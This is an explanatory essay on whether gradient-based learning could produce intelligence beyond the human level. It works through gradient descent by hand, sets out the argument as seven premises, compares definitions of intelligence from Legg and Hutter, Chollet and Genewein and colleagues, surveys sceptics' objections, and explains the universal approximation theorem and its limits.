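# Can gradient-based learning produce intelligence beyond the human level? The argument and its assumptions

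## The claim, its seven premises, and how gradient-based learning works

Gradient-based learning is the method that produces nearly all present-day artificial intelligence (AI). An engineer defines a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers and chooses a way to score its output. A computer runs the function on examples, calculates which direction to move each number to improve the score, moves them all a little, and repeats the process. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude were trained this way, and so was the core of the programs that beat the best human players at Go.

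Some researchers hold that gradient-based learning, carried far enough, can produce intelligence greater than ours. Others hold that it cannot, or that the claim means little until someone defines "greater". The two sides often address different questions, because the claim combines several: what a network could compute, what training actually finds, what the training examples reward, and what resources the process requires. Most of the disagreements depend on some detail of how the training works.

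### Networks, weights and loss

In ordinary programming, somebody who knows how to do a task writes down the steps. Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes machine learning as a search. The programmer supplies a template with blanks, and an algorithm looks for a good way to fill them. For tic-tac-toe, a program could list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and keep the winner, which would produce a strong player even if the programmer couldn't play well. Listing every strategy is infeasible for anything much larger. Deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind current AI, uses a neural network as the template and gradient descent as the search algorithm.

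The small network in Cotra's example takes in three numbers and outputs two. The first layer multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. It does this twice with different weights, so it uses six weights and produces two sums. Each sum then passes through a simple nonlinear function, most commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without this function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. The two results go into a second layer, which repeats the process with four more weights. The network therefore has ten weights, or parameters, and their values determine which function it computes. A network's input can be anything that people can write as a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a picture, the squares of a chessboard, or pieces of words.

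Working networks follow the same plan but are much larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe one, Meta's large language model (LLM) Llama 3.1 405B, in *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The model has 405 billion weights in 126 layers. It takes in a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The weights started out random, and nobody at Meta chose their final values.

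Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing. For a numerical prediction, the loss is often the squared difference between the output and the right answer. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of about 4.6.

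### Gradient descent by hand

The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry is a derivative: the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly while the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every parameter the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

A network with a single weight, *w*, shows how this works. It multiplies its input by *w*. Its only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, so the ideal weight is 3. The output is 2*w*, the loss is (2*w* − 6)², and the gradient is 4(2*w* − 6). The weight starts at 1, and the step size is 0.1.

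- **First step.** The output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 4 × (−4) = −16, so the new weight is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6.
- **Second step.** The output is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. The gradient is 4 × (−0.8) = −3.2, so the new weight is 2.6 + 0.32 = 2.92.

After two steps the output is 5.84 and the loss is under 0.03. The steps shrink because the slope flattens as the weight nears 3. A step size of 0.3 would be too large. The first step would carry the weight to 5.8 and nearly double the loss, and each later step would increase the loss further.

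The rule is the same for 405 billion weights as for one, whatever the numbers stand for. But the loss curve in this example is a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. The loss of a large network has a more complicated shape, and there is no general guarantee that going downhill from a random start will lead to a good set of weights.

Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all the weights in a single backward pass through the network. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would also work, but Llama would need 405 billion reruns for one step. Backpropagation starts at the output, works out how the loss depends on the last layer, and uses that result to do the same for the layer before. Take a chain of two weights, where the first multiplies the input *x* to give *h* and the second multiplies *h* to give the output *y*, with right answer *t*. The derivative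 for the second weight is 2(*y* − *t*) × *h*, and for the first weight it is 2(*y* − *t*) × (second weight) × *x*. The factor 2(*y* − *t*) appears in both, so the computer calculates it once. In a deep network, almost all the calculations overlap in this way.

The Llama figures show how much computation this saves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that processing 1,000 tokens takes 810 trillion arithmetical operations, or two per weight per token. They put the whole training run, on 15.6 trillion tokens, at about 38 septillion operations (38 followed by 24 zeros), or about six per weight per token. So learning from a token takes only about three times as much computation as reading it, and produces 405 billion derivatives, one for each weight.

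### From raw text to a working system

Developers apply the procedure to current language models in stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

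Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that this recasting of a problem deserves as much credit as the hardware. Language models, image generators and game players all use the same learning mechanism, but they differ in how much ingenuity it takes to build a usable error signal. For images, engineers add random noise to a picture and train the network to predict the noise. Chess is harder because the result is known only at the end of the game, so the network learns to predict how promising a position is, using its own estimates from later in the game as targets. Rothschild does not think this approach solves every problem. His counterexample is that deep networks still fail to recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them.

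After pretraining, the model learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a repeated loop of collecting attempts, computing a reward for each, and updating the model. The reward may come from human preferences, another AI model acting as judge, or an outcome that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. This is still gradient descent, with a different loss. For example, if the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, two of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version, the strength of the update for each answer is the difference between its reward and this average. The update therefore makes the two right answers more probable, with a strength of 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less probable, with a strength of 0.25 each.

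Reinforcement learning is attractive, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because recognising a good output is usually easier than producing a full set of good examples to copy. But a model that only repeats what has earned rewards so far explores a small part of what is possible and settles on a solution that is the best among similar ones, not necessarily the best overall. The results also depend on the model's earlier training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stage called mid-training, between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model on extra mathematics, science and code. It cites an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, which had already trained on plenty of such material, but failed entirely on Llama, which had not. The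 guide attributes the difference to Qwen's existing habit of sometimes correcting its own mistakes, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

The last ingredient is computation at the time of use. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers, and it can take more steps on a harder problem. Its weights do not change during this process. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this added computation and from the later training stages, whereas earlier improvements came mostly from larger pretraining runs. Rothschild makes a related distinction between the slow learning that sets the weights and the fast processing that the finished network carries out. He finds it striking that slow, error-correcting learning is enough to produce fast, flexible processing.

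### The argument in seven steps

Advocates seldom write the claim out as an argument. Written out, it needs at least these premises:

1. "More intelligent than humans" has a usable meaning, so that evidence can count for or against it.
2. Some neural network of a size that people could build computes behaviour that meets this standard.
3. Gradient descent can find the weights of such a network.
4. The training signal rewards going beyond human performance as well as matching it.
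5. What the network learns carries over to problems unlike the ones in its training.
6. The system learns new things fast enough, or knows so much already that it need not.
7. Developers can get hold of the data and computing power.

If all seven premises hold, gradient-based learning can produce intelligence beyond the human level. This conclusion doesn't address when that might happen or whether anyone should try to bring it about.

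People conflate premises 2 and 3 more often than any others. A well-known theorem states, roughly, that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, but Cotra points out that this does not show that training the network is practical. A network that writes insightful policy analysis might need a computer the size of Saturn and more training examples than there are atoms in the Milky Way. Or a small network might be enough, but gradient descent might have an astronomically small chance of finding its weights. She thinks neither is likely and that training such models will become affordable within decades, but this is her judgement about brains and computers, and she does not derive it from the theorem.

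Premise 4 depends on where the feedback comes from, which Cotra divides into three kinds. Training on records of what people did can only produce a model that approximates people, although many fast copies of such a model might get a lot done. Training on ratings of what people approve of can take a model further, because people can recognise work better than their own, as diners do when they enjoy food they could never cook. Training on measurements of what works, such as whether a chip uses less power or a proof is valid, doesn't limit the model to human ability, and could in principle reward strategies that no human judge would have recognised as good.

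A critic needs to refute only one of the seven premises to defeat the argument. But the premises are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives a misleading estimate for the conclusion: just under even odds if each premise is 90 per cent likely. A single trained system that clearly outdid people at some kind of work would establish, for that kind of work, that a capable network existed, that training had found it and that somebody had paid for it. Much of the argument can therefore be tested directly, one field at a time, and theory matters most where no such system exists yet.

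### Gradient descent alone, or with help

The conclusion can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, gradient descent produces all of the ability, and the trained network surpasses people when run by itself. This reading allows a chain of thought, since the network writes it, and a program that scores attempts during training, since that program only shapes the loss and isn't part of the finished model. On the loose reading, a larger system surpasses people, with a gradient-trained network at its core and other software around it, such as a search procedure, a web browser or a proof checker.

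Most products are already systems in the loose sense. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access and other components. Superhuman game play also began with such a system. Cotra describes AlphaGo as a network that proposed moves and a hand-written search algorithm that improved on them.

Some well-known sceptics reject only the strict reading. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that scaling up networks is not enough, and that networks should be combined with symbolic reasoning, meaning explicit rules and logic. Someone who accepts the loose reading could agree with much of this. Their remaining disagreement with Belle and Marcus would be partly about which component deserves the credit, and partly about the factual question of which one does the hard part.

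The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, shows how the readings differ. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude, and the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified the result. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that the AI could not have done it alone. If that is right, the proof satisfies neither reading, since neither allows for an expert human partner. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, concluded more broadly that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". That claim is about networks combined with checkers, whether the checker is used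 during training or afterwards. Anthropic had used such a combination a few months earlier for a lesser result, which came out of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians examined Claude's work, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version that passed the standard validation tool.

### Who makes the claim

Yudkowsky and Soares, the claim's best-known advocates, begin by arguing in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* that people could build a superhuman mind without understanding what intelligence is, because gradient descent does not require that understanding. They add that natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding. In *Why does gradient descent matter?* they distinguish the machinery that tunes the numbers from the AI, which is the tuned numbers themselves. Engineers write readable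 code for the machinery and know a lot about running it, but hardly anyone looks at the numbers.

The one-weight example gives them limited support, since the update rule uses no theory of the task. But this only removes an objection. Even if a search can succeed without understanding, it doesn't follow that this search will succeed at this task, which is what premise 3 asserts. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't commit themselves to present methods, which makes their position looser than even the loose reading. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, they say the answer is unclear, and that other approaches may get there if language models do not. Their confidence rests on the field's record of overcoming obstacles.

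Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, make a more guarded version of the argument in *From AGI to ASI*. They start from a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer can fully run. They argue that a large network, trained to predict a broad enough range of data, approximates the predicting half of that ideal. Planning and search would be added to the network. They write that this supports the conjecture that present methods can go quite far, "assuming sufficient model expressivity and powerful enough optimizers". Those two assumptions are almost identical to premises 2 and 3, so the theory assumes what critics deny. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also leave open how far models learn to plan from reinforcement learning without an added planner, and the choice between the strict and the loose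 reading depends largely on that.

### Where the sceptics aim

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses the vocabulary of theoretical computer science to sort the opposing arguments into five kinds. Its standard is human-level language, but anything that prevents a model from reaching the human level also prevents it from going beyond that level.

- **Uncomputable.** No computer of any design can do what people do with language. The physicist Roger Penrose argued along these lines from Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof.
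- **Intractable.** A computer could do it in principle, but the work would take impossibly long. Guerzhoy puts the philosopher Jerry Fodor here, for the argument that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general. He reads Fodor as saying that this may be so, which carries a lighter burden of proof than saying that it is.
- **Unlearnable.** The task is computable and tractable, but a language model cannot pick it up from a feasible amount of data.
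- **Unrepresentable.** No setting of the model's weights would do it. The phrase "stochastic parrots" suggests this, Guerzhoy thinks, because it likens language models to older programs that chose each word by looking at the previous few. Those programs really could not add two arbitrary numbers.
- **Category error.** Human language is not a computation at all, so the question of how well a computer performs it does not arise. Guerzhoy's examples include the linguist Noam Chomsky on moral thinking, and the claim by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that training on the form of language cannot lead to its meaning.

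The objections "uncomputable", "intractable" and "unrepresentable" all deny premise 2. "Unlearnable" denies premise 3, though it often also involves the limits on data in premise 7. The scheme has no category for objections to premise 4, because a model can reach the human level without any reward for exceeding it.

Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many of the arguments are ultimately about learnability, including some that seem to be about something deeper. Yann LeCun holds that a system needs an internal model of the world, and Judea Pearl that it needs to reason about interventions, meaning what would happen if one acted. Neither shows that a network could not contain such a model or reason in this way, so their doubt must be about whether training on text would teach it to.

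The finding partly reflects Guerzhoy's own rule. When a critic says that language models lack some mechanism, he classifies the argument as one about learnability by default, because large networks can represent nearly anything. Still, the rule seems fair, and it turns vague doubts into predictions that can be proved wrong. Bender and Koller predicted in 2020 that completing "Three plus five equals" would be beyond any pure language model, and GPT-3 soon did it. Guerzhoy is equally firm that hardly any of the sceptical arguments comes close to a proof. Usually the science of human thought is too undeveloped to establish the premises, or the known results cover only the worst case and not the typical one.

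A more recent impossibility argument partly fits the pattern. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) concede that representational capacity is not the obstacle. They argue that a network cannot learn the right function from data, because learning theory assumes that future cases come from the same fixed distribution as past ones, and human behaviour in an open world has no such distribution. They also doubt that there is a stable function from situations to intelligent responses for a network to approximate, an objection that none of Guerzhoy's five kinds quite covers.

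## What would count as surpassing human intelligence

Premise 1 is that "more intelligent than humans" has a usable meaning. It usually does for a single task such as Go, where one player beats the other. Comparing whole minds is harder, because someone has to choose the tasks, weigh them against each other, and decide whether speed and numbers count. Of the dozens of definitions researchers have proposed, three have shaped the argument about machines, and the same system can surpass humans under one but not another.

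### A score over every computable task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what expert definitions of intelligence have in common and arrived at the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined this mathematically, using an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for guessing how many land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually notice and change its guess.

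The agent's score is a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent: a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for any history so far.
- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
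- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A trillion random digits have high complexity, because any program that prints them has to contain more or less all of them.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
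- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. An agent that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the most complex one scores about 0.078, which is 80 times as much.

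The weights matter a great deal, so they need to be justified. They cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if each number is twice its position, but a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and giving simple environments more weight likewise rewards agents that guess the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. If the objection holds, the formula can still rank one agent above another that does worse in every environment, but there is no good reason to accept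 its ranking of two agents that do well in different environments.

No computer can calculate the score, because finding the shortest program for an environment would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and no general procedure can tell which. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their formula to the definition of a random sequence, which nobody can verify completely either, although statisticians have useful tests for it. A practical test would sample environments and weight the results. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and found that it was not straightforward.

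Another difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by no more than a fixed amount, but this can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for very capable agents and admit that they have no elegant solution.

The formula provides a continuous scale whose maximum is the score of Hutter's AIXI, the incomputable ideal agent from which Genewein and colleagues start their argument. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. By construction, no agent has a higher overall score, although a specialist can beat AIXI in a particular environment. Real systems can approach AIXI's score but not reach it. The human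 level has no special place on this scale. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would fall on it, and they suggest that a brain specialised for human senses may not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

A high score on a task can be misleading, because enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by engineers, can produce almost any level of skill without any ability to handle the unexpected. Chollet (2019) makes this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* with the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players at a restricted version of the game. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

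Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a learner acquires skills. Leaving out some of the averaging, each task contributes

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution the system contained at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training. If that training behaviour still works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score. If two learners reach the same skill on the same task, but one needs half as much combined knowledge and experience, the task adds twice as much to that learner's score. Chollet defines these quantities with the same shortest-program idea that Legg and Hutter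 use, so nobody can calculate his measure exactly either. His practical substitute is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles new to both the test-taker and its developers, with about three worked examples each.

Under this definition, Chollet treats the training algorithm and the untrained network together as the intelligent system. The trained network is its product, which he thinks is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. To surpass human intelligence, gradient descent would therefore have to be a better learner than people. One could instead treat the trained model as the learner, since a language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. But anything relevant to the task that it absorbed in training would then count as prior knowledge and lower its score.

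Several later papers accept Chollet's measure but not the claim that it captures the whole of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence and doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which measures learning by the energy it uses, distinguishes what a system has accumulated from how efficiently it is adding more. On this account, a system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at that moment but "not zero intelligence". This seems right, because a frozen network that answered every open question in medicine would get no credit under Chollet's definition, yet nearly everyone who hopes for or fears superhuman machines would count it as one.

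Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a guide for research and says that other definitions may be valid. He accepts that machines could surpass people, either by learning more efficiently or by learning a wider range of things, and sees no reason to think that human efficiency is the upper limit. Premise 6 covers the factual question of whether present systems learn efficiently enough.

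### Comparison with people

Comparing machines with people directly is simpler. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, does this and keeps the Legg–Hutter score as theoretical background. It defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. "Artificial superintelligence" (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts in almost every domain of human activity.

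Under one proposed standard, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Twenty thousand such experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to beat their result within one year.

The comparison limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more, so the human standard would otherwise rise as technology improves. In the extreme case, the experts could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding people to it no longer helps. They rejected this definition partly because it might set a far higher bar, since people who use AI may keep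 contributing for a long time.

A system that matched experts in every subject but exceeded them in none would fall in the wide gap in ability between a median person and a research field. Genewein and colleagues say this would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they do not name it. It would already be unlike any living person, because nobody is an expert in everything.

Nobody can run the test that the standard for superintelligence describes. The groups are hypothetical, and even a real group could not spend ten years on most problems just to provide a comparison. The nearest substitute is a problem that a whole field has already spent decades on, and such problems are much more common in mathematics than in fields such as management.

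### Four hard cases

Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, because it can do only one thing. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind Deep Blue's play to its engineers. Kasparov's play does show intelligence, since he had to learn chess with abilities that also serve for other things. Genewein and colleagues exclude even AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

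**A human-level mind that runs a thousand times faster** would get the same Legg–Hutter score if it gave the same answers sooner, because the formula does not include clock time and the environment waits for each action. Legg and Hutter defend leaving out such considerations. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But a fast mind could also use its speed to think more before each action, which might improve its answers and raise its score. Chollet's measure counts information, not hours, so speed does not affect it, although he mentions that time could be added.

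Speeding up one ordinary mind a thousandfold would not obviously make it a superintelligence in this sense. It would do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year, while the twenty thousand experts of 2010 would do 200,000 years of work in their decade. The fast mind would make up some of the difference because it would never have to explain its progress to a colleague or wait for one. It would also easily beat any individual of similar ability in work with a deadline.

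**A million copies of one competent worker** would supply enough labour, doing a million years of work in one year, five times the experts' total. But they would lack variety. A million copies of a good bookkeeper would not include a chemist unless some of them learned chemistry. Genewein and colleagues say that running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent, but that an organisation of copies could be much more capable than its members. Their definition allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. The Legg–Hutter framework allows it too, because it considers only inputs and outputs, and so counts a million copies behind one input and one output as one agent. No definition can determine how well the copies would work together.

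A system that is brilliant at proofs but poor at simple errands is the most realistic case, and the one on which the measures differ most. Its failures at errands might lower its Legg–Hutter score only slightly. The score gives more weight to simple environments, but "simple" here means that a short program can describe the environment. The rules of a formal proof system are short, while a realistic shop with a queue and a broken card reader would take a very long program. Under Chollet's definition, the result depends on the value somebody assigns to proofs and to errands, a choice he acknowledges is subjective.

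Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to be superhuman at virtually everything, so a system that fails at ordinary errands does not qualify. They expect real systems to have uneven abilities, and they think the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are. Such a system matches the median person last at the tasks it does worst, so there may never be a time when machines are only as intelligent as people.

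The advantage of requiring a system to surpass people at "virtually everything" is that we don't have to agree on how much each task counts, because a system that does better at nearly every task comes out ahead under almost any weighting. If a system is better at some tasks and worse at others, the overall ranking depends on the weights, and there may be no fact about whether the system or people are more intelligent.

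### Whether the notion is confused

Some prominent researchers think the vocabulary itself is a mistake. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "not absurd" but "a science-fiction term". He complains that the industry moved from "AI" to "AGI" to "superintelligence" as each word stopped impressing people. He also rejects an argument he attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, that we have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce this in silicon, make as many copies as we like, and pool what they learn. On this argument, the result is exponential growth and then superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

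This is mostly an objection to a forecast, and someone who agreed with all of it could still understand what it would mean for a machine to outperform a research field. Some of the steps are also more doubtful than others. Copying a program exactly is routine, and identical networks can share what they learn by averaging their gradients. The claim about the brain is far more open to dispute, but the argument from gradient descent does not need it. Jordan's objection is stronger on exponential growth, which does not follow from copying and pooling alone.

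In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He argued that people use the phrase for human intelligence, which is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck" because the human brain has too little memory to search through many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he holds that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and can therefore learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He added that it was remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved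 for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say we feel general because we cannot see our blind spots. Chollet, who also thinks human intelligence is specialised, illustrates this with route-finding. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points by eye, but they do worse than a very crude rule when asked for the longest route.

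LeCun's view seems to describe actual people more accurately than Hassabis's idealisation does. It is also compatible with machines surpassing us, because if human ability covers only a sliver of what is possible, there is plenty of room beyond it. LeCun even calls people bad at chess because machines are so much better. Machines could also be far ahead in practice on Hassabis's view, though it might seem to leave less room for them. A person with unlimited time and memory could learn whatever a machine could, but no such person exists.

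Goldfeder and colleagues also require that a definition set a feasible goal, be consistent, and allow progress to be assessed. They reject the Legg–Hutter definition as infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible problems. But as Chollet points out, the theorem gives every problem equal weight, and the problems found in our universe are far from an even sample. Legg and Hutter don't use equal weights either, and their formula can rank two agents even if both are far from the maximum.

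The charge of inconsistency applies to definitions that call a system "general" for doing what people do. It no longer applies if the definition drops that word and refers to "nearly all the cognitive tasks that people do". The demand for assessment is harder to meet, because comparing performance on every task would require an endless list of tests. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's definition may be tied so closely to one class of puzzle that it measures skill at those puzzles rather than intelligence.

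Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues propose replacing "general" intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do useful things that people cannot. They therefore need to define "exceed people" as much as anyone does.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fitness has no single unit, and even a very fit person would die on Venus. Yet results in running, swimming and sit-ups tend to go together, so a doctor can say that one patient is fitter than another. Such a ranking breaks down for somebody who swims superbly but cannot climb stairs. We can rank intelligence in the same way, but the ranking likewise breaks down when abilities are that uneven.

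### Three readings

"Surpassing human intelligence" can therefore mean at least three things that evidence could confirm or refute:

- **Narrow.** The system does better than the best people at one kind of work, such as playing Go or proving theorems.
- **Broad, against individuals.** A single running copy does better than an expert in each field, given the same time, on nearly all cognitive tasks.
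- **Broad, against groups.** The whole system, with all its copies and at its full speed, does better than large, well-organised groups of experts on nearly all cognitive tasks. This is close to what Genewein and colleagues mean by ASI.

All three readings concern performance, so a follower of Chollet could grant that a machine met one of them and still deny that it was intelligent. Chess engines met the narrow reading decades ago. The broad readings require much more of the remaining premises, both because there are more tasks to learn and because success is harder to define. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, but nothing comparable exists for most of what people do at work.

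## Whether a neural network can represent superhuman thought

All three readings of "surpassing human intelligence" concern performance, so premise 2 requires only that some neural network, of a size people could build, turn its inputs into better outputs than people would produce. The right weights have to exist, but training doesn't have to be able to find them. The approximation theorem mentioned earlier guarantees that such weights exist for almost any function from inputs to outputs, but only if the network can be as large as necessary.

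### What the universal approximation theorem proves

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single layer of units between the input and the output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function σ. The output is a weighted sum of the units' results:

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + α₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

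Here x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and σ is any continuous function that approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very large ones. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f of such lists and any margin of error ε above zero, there is a finite number of units N and a choice of weights and constants for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x.

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) independently proved a similar theorem under looser conditions. Their σ can have jumps, as long as it never decreases and goes from 0 to 1. The network can also approximate functions with jumps, except on a set of inputs whose total probability can be made as small as one likes. A 1993 result, described in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026), showed that a continuous σ works if and only if it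 is not a polynomial. This includes the most common choice today, which turns negative numbers into zero.

Networks with polynomial units cannot represent every function. If every unit squares its weighted sum, for example, the output is a quadratic however many units there are, and no quadratic can follow a curve with several humps. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, trained networks with polynomial units on arithmetic with remainders. Algebra alone was enough to predict the outcome of 99.8 per cent of 585 training runs. The networks almost immediately learned the tasks they could represent. On the others they could not fit even the training examples, and extra units would not have helped. A standard network fitted the training examples of every task. A lack of representational capacity can therefore be a barrier, but the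 networks in general use do not face this one.

A network with three units shows how the approximation works. Let σ be a step, equal to 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise, and let the target be x² for x between 0 and 1. The first unit switches on at x = 0.25 and adds 0.0625 to the output. The second adds 0.1875 at x = 0.5, and the third adds 0.3125 at x = 0.75. The output is a staircase that touches the curve at the start of each step. At x = 0.6 the first two units are on, so the output is 0.25, while the correct value is 0.36. The worst error is about 0.44, at x = 1. With 99 units, switching on at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, the worst error falls to about 0.02.

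### What it leaves out

The number of cells in the staircase grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With steps a tenth apart, the staircase needs about 10 cells for one input, 100 for two, and 10 billion for ten. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so it would need 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

Hornik and colleagues also proved that, for any finite list of inputs, a network with one unit per input can reproduce any outputs exactly. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A network that gives the best possible answer to every one of them therefore exists mathematically, with one unit per prompt, but nobody could build it because the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

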